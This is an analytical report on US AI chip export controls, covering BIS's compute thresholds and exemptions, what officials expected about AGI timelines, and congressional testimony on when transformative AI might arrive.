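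### Why BIS spared open models

BIS did not control the weights of open models, which anyone can download. Its regulations generally do not cover published information, and it also gave policy reasons. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It wrote that small research groups used open models to study safety, and that small companies had built many of the best translation applications with them. BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits outweighed the risks.

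This followed a July 2024 study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. In its *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA warned that open weights could plausibly increase risks by letting more people, including malicious ones, use and extend a model's abilities. But it recommended monitoring those risks rather than immediately restricting open weights, even for the largest systems, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. To collect evidence, the government could encourage standards and, where appropriate, require audits and disclosures.

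Under the exemption, a company that needed a license to send its weights to one firm in Brazil could publish them to the whole world, including the Chinese military, without a license. BIS could rely on most developers not wanting to give away their most expensive models, but companies could change that commercial decision.

### How the threshold could rise

A further exemption would raise the threshold as open models improved. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model. If matching that open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the threshold for closed models would rise to 3 × 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. The threshold could not fall again because, under the rule, exporters were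 not to lower it when training methods improved.

Companies could also train an open model further and keep the result private. The new weights stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded the higher of two limits:

- 2.5 × 10^25 operations (the preamble gives this as 2 × 10^25)
- 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best open model

In the example above, the second limit would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations, so a company could add nearly twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B without needing a license.

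These exemptions meant that the control on any particular closed model would probably be temporary. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If that gap persisted, the control on a closed model would end within about two years.

BIS wrote that a staged release would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread around the world. This reason for delay did not depend on AGI being near.

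### Objections to counting operations

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had objected to compute thresholds a few months earlier, when BIS proposed rules to carry out the executive order's reporting requirement. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that a model trained with a lot of compute could be harmless, while a better-designed model trained with less could be dangerous. ITIF wanted thresholds that were based on performance and updated as AI changed.

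DeepSeek's V3, released three weeks before the framework, is an example of the problem. It uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most tests. V3 was open and therefore exempt, but a closed model built the same way would also have been far below the threshold.

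BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It cited research showing that, for a given design, more training compute tends to produce a better model. It also noted that developers set a compute budget before training starts. A company can therefore tell in advance whether it will need a license, but it can't measure a model's performance until the model exists. These are sensible reasons for using compute as a first test, but weaker reasons for letting developers send a closed model below the threshold wherever they like, however well it performs.

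A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. BIS anticipated this and required the developer to add the larger model's training operations to the total if that model was closed and had generated unpublished data for more than a tenth of the small model's training. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train the large model and 2 × 10^25 to train the small one would have exceeded the threshold. But the rule covered only the export of the resulting weights, so it did little to stop a developer in China from collecting an American model's answers over the internet and training on them there.

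The third problem is computing done after training. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. BIS counted the training that teaches a model to reason this way, but not the computing it uses while answering. Two models with the same training compute could therefore differ greatly in ability. The framework's chip limits partly address this, because a country with few chips can't run such a model at length for many users, but a small group that wanted help with one weapon would need far fewer chips.

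### Is the threshold a timeline claim?

A threshold of 10^26 operations implies a timeline only when combined with an expectation of when developers will reach it. BIS wrote that developers were increasing the scale of their largest models "by several multiples each year". If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so developers would reach a threshold at twice the training compute of the largest existing models in about half a year. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but that the most advanced ones might do so soon.

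BIS made a more detailed forecast when it set chip limits for vetted companies outside the partner countries. In each country, such a company could have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, 120,000 in early 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS described these amounts as "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind what the most advanced models would need. BIS therefore expected the leading developers to need about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026.

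If a generation lasts about a year, BIS's warning about the "next generation" means it expected significantly more dangerous models by around early 2026. This forecast is more precise than anything in its earlier rules. The warning still scores only 1 on the scale of explicitness, because BIS predicted help with weapons and cyberattacks, not AGI, and did not claim that a short period would settle who led in AI. The threshold is also weak evidence of what officials expected in 2025, since they took it from an order written fifteen months earlier.

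Developers crossed the threshold quickly. Outside researchers estimated that xAI had used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. By late 2026 the newest models from the leading American companies were very probably all above the threshold, but no one outside can count them exactly because those companies seldom publish their training compute.

BIS's prediction about when the danger would arrive is harder to check. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. This fits BIS's expected timing. But it can't confirm that 10^26 was the right threshold, because Anthropic had not established that the model posed this risk, and no figure for the model's training compute has been published.

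## What did the officials who designed the controls expect from AI?

The Biden administration never said in its chip rules when AGI might arrive. The officials behind the rules have since said more about their thinking, and several had written about chips and AI before they joined the government. By 2021, a small group of White House advisers was convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI, and some former officials say they had AGI in mind. Others were thinking about missiles, cyberattacks or the Chinese military's growing use of AI. Four of the leading officials have given long interviews about the controls, but none of them named a year by which they thought, in 2022, that AGI would arrive.

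### What they wrote before taking office

Several of the designers came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One was Saif Khan, who later worked on technology policy in the White House. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China could not run advanced chip factories without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If all three refused to sell them, China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain such factories for the foreseeable future.

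Khan and Flynn wanted to keep China buying its best chips from democracies, which could then refuse to supply particular buyers or uses. They aimed to keep chips out of advanced weapons and technologies for "surveillance and oppression". Their argument scores 0 on the scale of explicitness because it doesn't depend on a forecast about AI.

In 2022, BIS restricted the machines, as Khan and Flynn had proposed, but it also cut off everyone in China from advanced AI chips, which gave up much of a supplier's influence over a dependent customer. The 2020 plan was long-term, because keeping a rival dependent is useful for as long as the dependence lasts. It would have appealed less to someone who expected AI to settle the competition within five years.

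Khan emphasized AI more in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, where he again recommended keeping China dependent on imported chips, especially the logic chips that run AI. He argued that democracies could then ensure that technologies based on these chips "are developed and deployed safely and ethically". This goal is much broader than keeping chips out of weapons laboratories, but it is not a claim about how fast AI would improve.

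Tarun Chhabra, who later coordinated technology policy at the White House, co-wrote *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a report on how democracies should cooperate on AI. In its summary, *Agile Alliances* called the task urgent and warned that authoritarian governments, including those in Beijing and Moscow, were using AI and sales of censorship and surveillance tools to gain a strategic edge. It based the urgency on those governments' actions rather than on the pace of AI research.

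In the summer of 2020, Ben Buchanan, later a White House adviser on AI, published an article in Foreign Affairs called "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". He recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast interview recorded in late 2025, that he had argued Americans should focus on computing power instead of data. Many commentators then thought that China's huge population would give it a decisive advantage in data.

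The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, published its final report in March 2021. It urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, a goal that Jake Sullivan called inadequate eighteen months later. It also wanted Japan and the Netherlands to help deny China the lithography machines best suited to making chips at 16 nanometers or below. BIS used the same threshold for logic chips in 2022. The commission proposed narrower limits on AI chips, aimed at human rights abuses.

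In their report, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and they wanted American defense and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI by 2025. Neither date was a prediction of when AGI would arrive.

Between these proposals and October 2022, the plan for AI chips changed from restricting certain uses to restricting a whole country. If officials believed that large models would matter enormously, that could explain the change, because anyone with enough chips can train one. The reason BIS gave, that it could no longer tell Chinese civilian buyers from military ones, could also explain it.

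### What former officials told WIRED

In August 2025, WIRED published an account of how the controls came about, based on interviews with more than ten former officials and experts. Some had AGI explicitly in mind, and some feared that AI would learn to build better AI. Others worried about specific dangers such as cyberattacks, and others about hypersonic missiles.

That last fear supplies the premise missing from the "critical window" argument of January 2025. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China and develops AI that doubles the speed of its research. By the time China develops the same AI a year later, American researchers will have made two years' worth of progress at the old speed. The lead will have doubled, and it will keep growing if each advance speeds up the next. Delaying China's access to chips by a year could then extend the American lead by far more than a year.

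WIRED's account does not establish how many officials believed this, or whether those officials made the decisions. Several departments had to agree to the controls, but they could have different reasons for doing so. An official worried about missiles and one worried about AGI could both support the same limit on chips.

### Scaling laws and the White House group

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out what they call scaling laws. These are regular patterns in how AI models improve as developers increase training compute, data and model size. In 2020 a team at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, measured the pattern for language models. The team looked at a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, and found roughly this relationship:

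loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times as much by about 21 percent, if developers also enlarge the model and its training data suitably. The improvement is slow but very regular, so a company can predict, before paying for a bigger training run, that the run will produce a better model.

OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, and training it on about 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Buchanan said this convinced him and others who were about to join the Biden administration that computing power was crucial.

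The scaling law does not provide a date for AGI. A model at the diffusion framework's threshold of 10^26 operations would need about 320 times the training compute of GPT-3, and the formula predicts that its loss would be about 25 percent lower than GPT-3's. But the formula does not predict when a company will pay for such a model or what jobs the model will be able to do. Someone who accepted the scaling law in 2020 had good reason to hold a level 1 belief, that AI would get better and that it mattered who owned the chips.

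Buchanan named five people in the group that arrived at the White House in 2021 with these convictions: Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. He said Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope" while most senior officials were occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. The group spent 2021 and 2022 putting the controls in place. Buchanan called his own view "always maximalist", and he would have liked to restrict high-bandwidth memory sooner and to use the 2023 measure of performance density in the first rule.

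Buchanan also gave a reason for choosing chips that has little to do with how soon powerful AI might come. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had asked whether the government could find ten other technologies like this one. Buchanan thought there were others, but that AI, chips and chipmaking equipment together offered "by far the highest leverage". A few companies in friendly countries controlled the supply of something China badly needed, which is rare.

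In March 2025, six weeks after leaving government, Buchanan told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He did not love the term AGI but thought it would fit. This is a level 3 statement about what he expected in 2025. AI had advanced a great deal since he worked on the 2022 rule, so the statement is much weaker evidence of what he expected then.

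### The reason that was easiest to explain

ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider asked Buchanan about AGI and the government's chip policies. Buchanan replied that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said officials had justified them by citing the chips' use in nuclear weapons work, codebreaking and other areas "before even considering really powerful AI systems", and that everything in this justification was true.

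Chhabra described the same justification differently in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025. He said that language model development had been "a big focus" when the controls were put in place, but that "the easiest thing for people to understand at the time" was that computers with these chips could model nuclear explosions and help design weapons. He added that this was true, but not at a scale that export controls would really affect.

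Simple arithmetic shows what he meant. Schneider put the share of chips that go to nuclear modeling and similar work at 2 percent or less. Suppose Chinese buyers want 100,000 chips a year, of which weapons laboratories need 2,000. Controls that keep out 90 percent of the chips would still let in 10,000, five times what the laboratories need. A company that wants 50,000 chips to train one large model would be at least 40,000 short.

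The two men agree that the weapons argument was true but give it different weight. Buchanan considers it a sufficient reason for the controls, while Chhabra's account implies that it could not have justified controls of this kind on its own. If Chhabra is right, the preamble to the 2022 rule gave the most prominence to a reason that mattered less to some of the rule's designers. The preamble might then have omitted the future of AI simply because few people in 2022 would have followed the argument, and not because of anything in export control law. Chhabra said that getting people to think even a year or two ahead had been a perpetual problem while AI was improving exponentially.

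Officials could focus on language models without expecting AGI. Schneider asked Chhabra how much a single-digit or low-double-digit percent chance of very radical AI had influenced policy. Chhabra described what AI could already do in coding and hacking, but did not say whether such a chance had played any part.

He was more explicit about the present. He expected "transformative capabilities" within three years and argued that even a 60 or 70 percent probability would have large consequences for national strategy. By then he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, so this level 3 statement was a company's view, not the government's.

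Chhabra also gave a historical reason for seeking the largest possible lead. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a group called CoCom. According to Chhabra, they did not aim to keep the Soviets just two generations behind. That idea became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States no longer had a major rival that was planning to fight it. He said officials had to reconsider once they concluded that China was such a rival. They could have reached that conclusion without any opinion about AI.

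### Sullivan's Situation Room exercise

In 2022, Sullivan started a series of meetings to prepare the government for the possible arrival of AGI, he told TIME in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. In the White House Situation Room, officials simulated a race for AGI between the United States and China to anticipate what each side would do and how the race might unfold. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

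The Commerce Department, which is responsible for the controls, took part, as did the departments of Defense, State and Energy, the White House science office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The meetings are the best evidence that officials included AGI in their planning in the year of the first chip controls. But Sullivan did not say whether the meetings began before the rule came out in October, or whether anyone used them to decide which chips to restrict.

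The White House prepares for events that would be terrible if they happened, including ones that probably won't, so planning for an event does not mean expecting it. In the fall of 2022, intelligence officials told Biden there was a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Russia's lines in Ukraine collapsed catastrophically. Sullivan said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that officials ran exercises in the Situation Room for that possibility too.

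Sullivan described his own view of AGI in the same way in 2025, when he told the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution that in office he had taken the possibility of transformative AI in the near future very seriously. He called it "a distinct possibility" that the government had to base its plans on. But he did not believe it was certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed about it. In October 2024, he had also publicly told the government to prepare for a range of outcomes.

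Sullivan said the "original impetus" for the controls was the common-sense view that a rival should not receive something it could use to gain a national security advantage, whether in a particular weapons system or by building very powerful AI. He said that language models then changed how officials thought about this advantage and about which technologies belonged inside the "small yard". He seems to think language models reshaped an existing policy, whereas Chhabra remembers them as a major concern from the beginning. Both could be right, since an adviser who works on technology full time may anticipate a development before his boss does.

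When Schneider asked how officials had decided how strict to make the controls, Sullivan gave three considerations:

- the risk that China would retaliate
- the need to separate chips that mattered for national security from ordinary commercial ones
- the need to keep allies, companies and the rest of the government on board

None of these depends on when AGI will arrive. Later in the interview, Sullivan complained that the government and AI companies were designing strategies with "a lot of hidden assumptions". He said the right policies would be different if AGI was close than if AI would improve slowly and unevenly, but that people did not work out how confident they were in either case. He was talking about AI strategy in general in 2025, but he also did not mention such an estimate when he described how officials set the 2022 controls.

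He made his most urgent statement in his last days in office, so it was not influenced by later events. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published five days after the diffusion framework, reported that he had called its reporters to give a warning. It paraphrased him as saying that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or the United States won the AI arms race. This scores 2. It shows that a named senior official, and not only an anonymous one, thought in terms of a critical window by January 2025, but ChatGPT was already two years old by then.

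Sullivan's later statements have been less dramatic. He told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender to China. He defended the controls again in Foreign Affairs in 2026.

### Estevez, Raimondo and the limits of delay

Alan Estevez, who signed off on the rules as head of BIS, gave the most traditional explanation. He told The Wire China in June 2026 that the future of military operations would be "driven through artificial intelligence", which would improve autonomous weapons, command and logistics. He said officials at the Pentagon had tried never to send American forces into a fair fight, and he compared giving China the best chips to showing it how to build a better radar.

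This statement scores 1 because Estevez expected military AI to become more complex and more robust but gave no date. It closely matches his remarks in the fall of 2022 about radar, sensors and precision weapons. He presented the controls as a continuation of work that began in the first Trump administration, which had stopped ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China.

He described a checklist that officials went through before each major control. They asked what they were trying to achieve, which in this case was "to slow down AI development for military applications in China". They then asked whether the control was likely to work, whether they could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies and how China might retaliate. He did not mention a question about how long the delay had to last.

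Estevez called the controls "a time-based tool" that would be useful until China could make something as good, at which point there would be no reason to keep them. An official who expected AGI soon would have a second deadline in mind, the arrival of AGI. If the controls lasted until then, they would have achieved most of their purpose, even if China caught up in chips a year later.

Raimondo, Estevez's boss, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand" and that investment in American chipmaking mattered more than export controls. The remark surprised people because a year earlier she had promised to restrict any redesigned chip that enabled China to do AI. Within a month of the remark, she was presenting the diffusion framework to reporters. When The Wire China asked Estevez about the remark, he said they both believed the controls would be effective only for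 a limited time.

If that is what Raimondo meant, her remark is consistent with supporting a temporary delay. It fits poorly with a belief that the next two or three years would be decisive, because holding China back for that long would then be enormously valuable. The remark is reasonable evidence that she did not see the controls mainly as a way to hold China back through a decisive few years, though one phrase from an interview can't establish what she believed.

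Estevez also described the diffusion framework differently from the "every minute counts" briefing, without mentioning a decisive period in AI. He said he "wasn't a big fan" of some factors in the rule but thought it laid out a good method. He defended its requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and remote access, and said its main purpose was not to reduce the number of chips going to countries like those in the Middle East.

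### How Japan and the Netherlands came to join

BIS needed Japan and the Netherlands to adopt controls too, because their companies could have sold China many of the machines that American companies could no longer sell there. Japan's new controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, nine and eleven months after the American rule.

Estevez told The Wire China that, in negotiations, American officials had a number of times got their allies "to see things the way we saw them". He said the allies adopted controls because they, like the United States, were concerned about China's military modernization. He did not mention AGI as part of the case.

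The United States could also have used the foreign direct product rule to restrict Japanese and Dutch machines that depended on American technology, and the governments Estevez negotiated with knew this. He said some countries would have preferred it, because they could then have blamed Washington for the lost sales. He was reluctant to use the rule against allies because the United States needed them for other things, and in negotiations he would ask himself, "How hard can I push now without breaking something else, somewhere else?" Japan, for example, hosts the US Navy's Seventh Fleet.

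Under the resulting compromise, American companies could not service advanced chipmaking machines in China, but Japanese and Dutch companies still could. Estevez cared more about stopping major repairs than routine servicing, which he thought Chinese engineers could do themselves. He said the allies did put controls on major repairs.

Chhabra said the hardest decisions for allies involved lost market share and the fear of Chinese coercion. In his experience, the White House had to deal directly with the offices of other heads of government, because trade, defense and foreign ministries wanted different things. He also found that allies took a request more seriously when the United States had already acted. Estevez had given the same reason for moving first in October 2022.

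An assessment in War on the Rocks attributes the agreement to persistent diplomacy, extensive technical consultations and a clear national security justification. It adds that the Biden administration had built goodwill in Europe and Japan, partly by working with them on sanctions and export controls against Russia.

Sullivan acknowledged to ChinaTalk that China got more chipmaking equipment because the United States negotiated with its allies instead of coercing them, but he thought coercion would have damaged the alliances over time. Buchanan described a blanket ban under the foreign direct product rule as the more aggressive option.

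If an official was confident in October 2022 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025, eleven months of negotiation would have taken more than a quarter of the remaining time. An official who expected a rivalry lasting decades would have considered that a reasonable delay for the sake of keeping allies. The administration's patience is therefore evidence against the idea that very short timelines drove the policy, but only weak evidence, because a new chipmaking machine takes a long time to install and bring into full production. Even an official who expected AGI by 2025 might have cared more about finished chips, which BIS had already restricted without waiting for allies.

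### How reliable are these recollections?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the first chip rule. Nearly all the interviews took place in 2025 or 2026. By then almost everyone took AI seriously, and an official could easily remember being more certain in 2022 than he had been. Buchanan said that many of the hypotheses he had held in 2021 but could not prove "have come true". The best way to guard against hindsight is to compare what officials say now with what they or their colleagues published before the rule.

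| Later claim | Support in writing from before October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Computing power would be central to AI (Buchanan) | Strong. He argued this in Foreign Affairs in 2020. |
| China's access to chipmaking machines was a crucial weakness (Estevez) | Strong. Khan and Flynn made the argument in 2020, and the National Security Commission on AI followed in 2021. |
| Language models were a big focus of the 2022 controls (Chhabra) | Indirect. GPT-3 and the scaling laws were public by 2020, but the early chip proposals stressed weapons, surveillance and dependence on imports. |
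| Some officials had AGI explicitly in mind (WIRED) | Weak. The main arguments in the early chip proposals did not depend on AGI. |

The three officials' later jobs give them reasons to describe the controls as farsighted. Chhabra works at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and campaigns for strict chip controls. Buchanan disclosed to ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. McGuire joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, where he writes about the policy he helped make. But their beliefs may have led them to these jobs rather than the other way around, since people who expected powerful AI in 2022 were more likely than others to want to work on it afterward.

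Chhabra's comment about nuclear modeling is more credible than most because it is awkward for him. He would have found it easier to say, as Buchanan did, that the published reasons were good enough. Estevez's account is credible because it hardly changed between 2022 and 2026. The two accounts are compatible, since Chhabra was describing the concerns of the White House technology staff and Estevez those of a former Pentagon official at the Commerce Department.

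Podcasts about AI and China mostly invite guests who are interested in AI. Commerce Department lawyers and the Defense Department officials who reviewed the rule have said much less in public, and they may never have thought about AGI. WIRED reached a wider group, but some of its sources were anonymous, so readers cannot check what they wrote before 2022 or where they work now. The records of Sullivan's Situation Room meetings would be better evidence than any interview, because officials produced them before they knew how AI would develop, but those records remain classified.

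## What has Congress been told about when transformative AI will arrive?

In June 2025, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic told a House committee that he expected transformative AI at the end of 2026 and asked for stronger chip controls. Jeffrey Kessler, President Trump's head of BIS, had testified thirteen days earlier about smuggling, staffing and Chinese chip production. Several other witnesses backed the controls without giving a date for powerful AI.

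### What BIS asked for

On June 12, 2025, Kessler asked a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee for $303 million for BIS. He said the increase was a matter of national security in the global AI race, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The hearing's title referred to "the AI Arms Race". The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, spoke of a "historic inflection point" in his opening remarks, published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement* (2025).

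Nimitz Tech's newsletter summary of the hearing, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), reports that Kessler confirmed frequent attempts to divert chips and promised strict security conditions on sales to the Gulf states. Huizenga asked whether BIS should treat AI as a general-purpose technology or as something closer to a military asset. Kessler compared it to civil nuclear technology, which is useful but dangerous if misused. The comparison makes no claim about future AI, so it scores 0 on the scale of explicitness. The summary contains no forecast of AGI, though it may have left out a passing remark.

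He did talk about the timing of Chinese chip production. He said Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but warned against "a false sense of security" because China was "catching up quickly", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also focused on enforcement when he testified to a House appropriations subcommittee in April 2026. He argued that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

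Kessler returned to the House on July 14, 2026, for another budget hearing with "AI Arms Race" in its title. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), mentions AI only in the title. He reported that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and said his agents had more cases than they could handle. He wanted to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669.

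Representative Young Kim also asked him about Chinese companies getting American-designed chips through overseas foundry subsidiaries (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). Legis1 reported that the hearing produced the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200 chips were being shipped to China.

### Anthropic's date

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI on June 25, 2025. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) predicted that "powerful AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He meant systems far beyond those of the time, which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His first recommendation was to maintain and strengthen the controls on chip exports to China. He wrote that the existing controls had already held back China's production of AI chips "during a critical window in AI development".

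This is a level 3 claim, and Clark used it directly to argue for chip controls. BIS had not made such an argument in any of its chip preambles by then.

He was more definite when members questioned him, saying, "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). In his written statement he had said only that such AI *could* be built by about then. Elsewhere in the hearing he spoke of "single-digit years", and of a conversation about social changes that the country would need to be ready for in three or four years.

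These dates don't necessarily conflict, because a company could build a system in 2026 that took until 2029 to change the economy. For chip policy, the 2026 date matters most if the main danger is that China uses such a system for hacking or weapons research. The 2029 date matters most if the main danger is that China's economy pulls ahead, since that would require enough chips to run the system on a very large scale.

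Representative Ritchie Torres asked Clark how close China was to matching TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. Clark said it was "multiple years" behind. He did not connect this answer with his forecast, but the two make a strong argument for the controls, because together they imply that the controls would still be working when powerful AI arrived.

The same forecast is a poor argument for new controls that take effect slowly. Mark Beall, another witness, told the committee that export controls always had a "lagging effect". He said the United States restricted chips in 2022 but took a long time to enforce the restrictions, so the chips kept reaching China. If Congress takes a year to pass a bill and chipmakers take another year to comply, the law will come too late for AI due in 18 months. Anyone who accepted Clark's date should have prioritized measures that work immediately, such as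 refusing licenses and catching smugglers.

Anthropic gave Congress a looser timeline five months later. Tarun Chhabra, the former White House adviser who had joined the company, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on December 2, 2025. Chhabra (2025) wrote in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. This prediction also scores 3.

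The period Clark named had begun by December 2026. AI had become much more capable by then, but "a country of geniuses" is too vague a standard to say definitively whether his forecast has come true.

### Two witnesses who gave no date

Beall had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. One was a familiar contest for commercial and military advantage, and the other was a race to superintelligence, which Beall (2025) wrote "cannot be won – only survived".

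He said nobody knew when AGI might arrive but cited a "San Francisco consensus" that it could be sooner than anyone was prepared for. He later described superintelligence as a theoretical technology that "could come about in the next several years". This scores 1 because he presented it as a possibility to prepare for, much as Jake Sullivan did in 2024.

Beall wanted to make chips trackable after sale and to stop Chinese companies from renting them remotely. He cited an estimate that smugglers brought 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. But he also wanted the government to consider narrow talks with Beijing about superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, it is dangerous whichever country builds it, and chip controls can at best allow more time to learn how to control it.

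The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, ran a defense think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) wrote that it was "difficult, if not impossible, to predict" how AI would develop. He expected a competition lasting years and decades. He still told members that export controls were "extremely important", and that similar controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He did not think export controls would be sufficient, because China would improve over time. His forecast scores 0, and his support for the controls did not depend on a forecast.

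### What members said about AGI

Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". He was preparing the AGI Safety Act, a bill that would require AGI to follow human values and laws.

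Torres said the first country to reach superintelligence "will likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century". Biden's officials had spoken of a critical window in January 2025 but left this premise largely unstated. Torres did not say when any country would reach superintelligence, so his statement is consistent with either a long race or a short one.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to a forecast when he said he understood that AI systems would "soon" be able to do their own research and development. Beall replied that an AI able to build its own successors was the "very clear red line in which the danger starts". Moran's statement scores 3 if automated AI research counts as equivalent to AGI, as Beall's answer suggests. Moran did not link the statement to a particular chip control, but he asked how the United States could keep Chinese systems from gaining the same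 ability.

Krishnamoorthi's claim about China is doubtful. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan is mainly about getting industries to use AI. Some heads of Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money to spend on it than their American rivals.

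### Arguments that did not need a date

The belief that AI will be enormously important can support either restricting chips or selling them. In May 2025, four company heads testified at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said that the country leading in AI would "shape the 21st century global order". He used this to argue against the diffusion framework, which he said would have handed important markets to China. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted broad sales of American chips to countries that agreed to stop diversion. She warned that the United States would otherwise face "another Huawei".

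Sam Altman of OpenAI told the senators that AI would be "at least as big as the internet, maybe bigger". This statement scores 1 and was much milder than his prediction, a few months earlier, that AGI would arrive during Trump's term. He then asked for investment in data centers, chips and energy.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on January 14, 2026, after Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China. The Republican chairman, Brian Mast, objected that these chips "affect real wars, real weapons, real war powers", Medill on the Hill reported. The economist Oren Cass told the committee that advanced AI computing enabled "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", and that denying it to adversaries was a matter of national security. Cass then admitted he had copied this message word for word from the Trump administration.

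Jon Finer, Sullivan's former deputy, testified in a personal capacity. Finer (2026) wrote in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* that the Biden controls had come "not a moment too soon" because AI was advancing rapidly and was almost certainly the most consequential general-purpose technology "of our lifetime". This scores 1. Finer described the aim as keeping, and in some areas increasing, the American technological lead. Sullivan said something similar in September 2022, before ChatGPT, so hindsight probably did not shape this part of Finer's account much.

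At an April hearing of the House select committee, the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch compared selling China the best chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

David Feith, who had handled technology policy on Trump's National Security Council, made the most detailed case in June. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power would probably decide the competition in AI. He said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He expected that Huawei would probably produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. His 2027 date was for the gap in chips, not for the arrival of transformative AI, and his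 claims about AI score 1.

Kessler told Congress in 2025 that China was catching up quickly in the chip race, but Feith told it in 2026 that China was falling further behind. The case for the controls depends more on powerful AI coming soon if Kessler was right than if Feith was.

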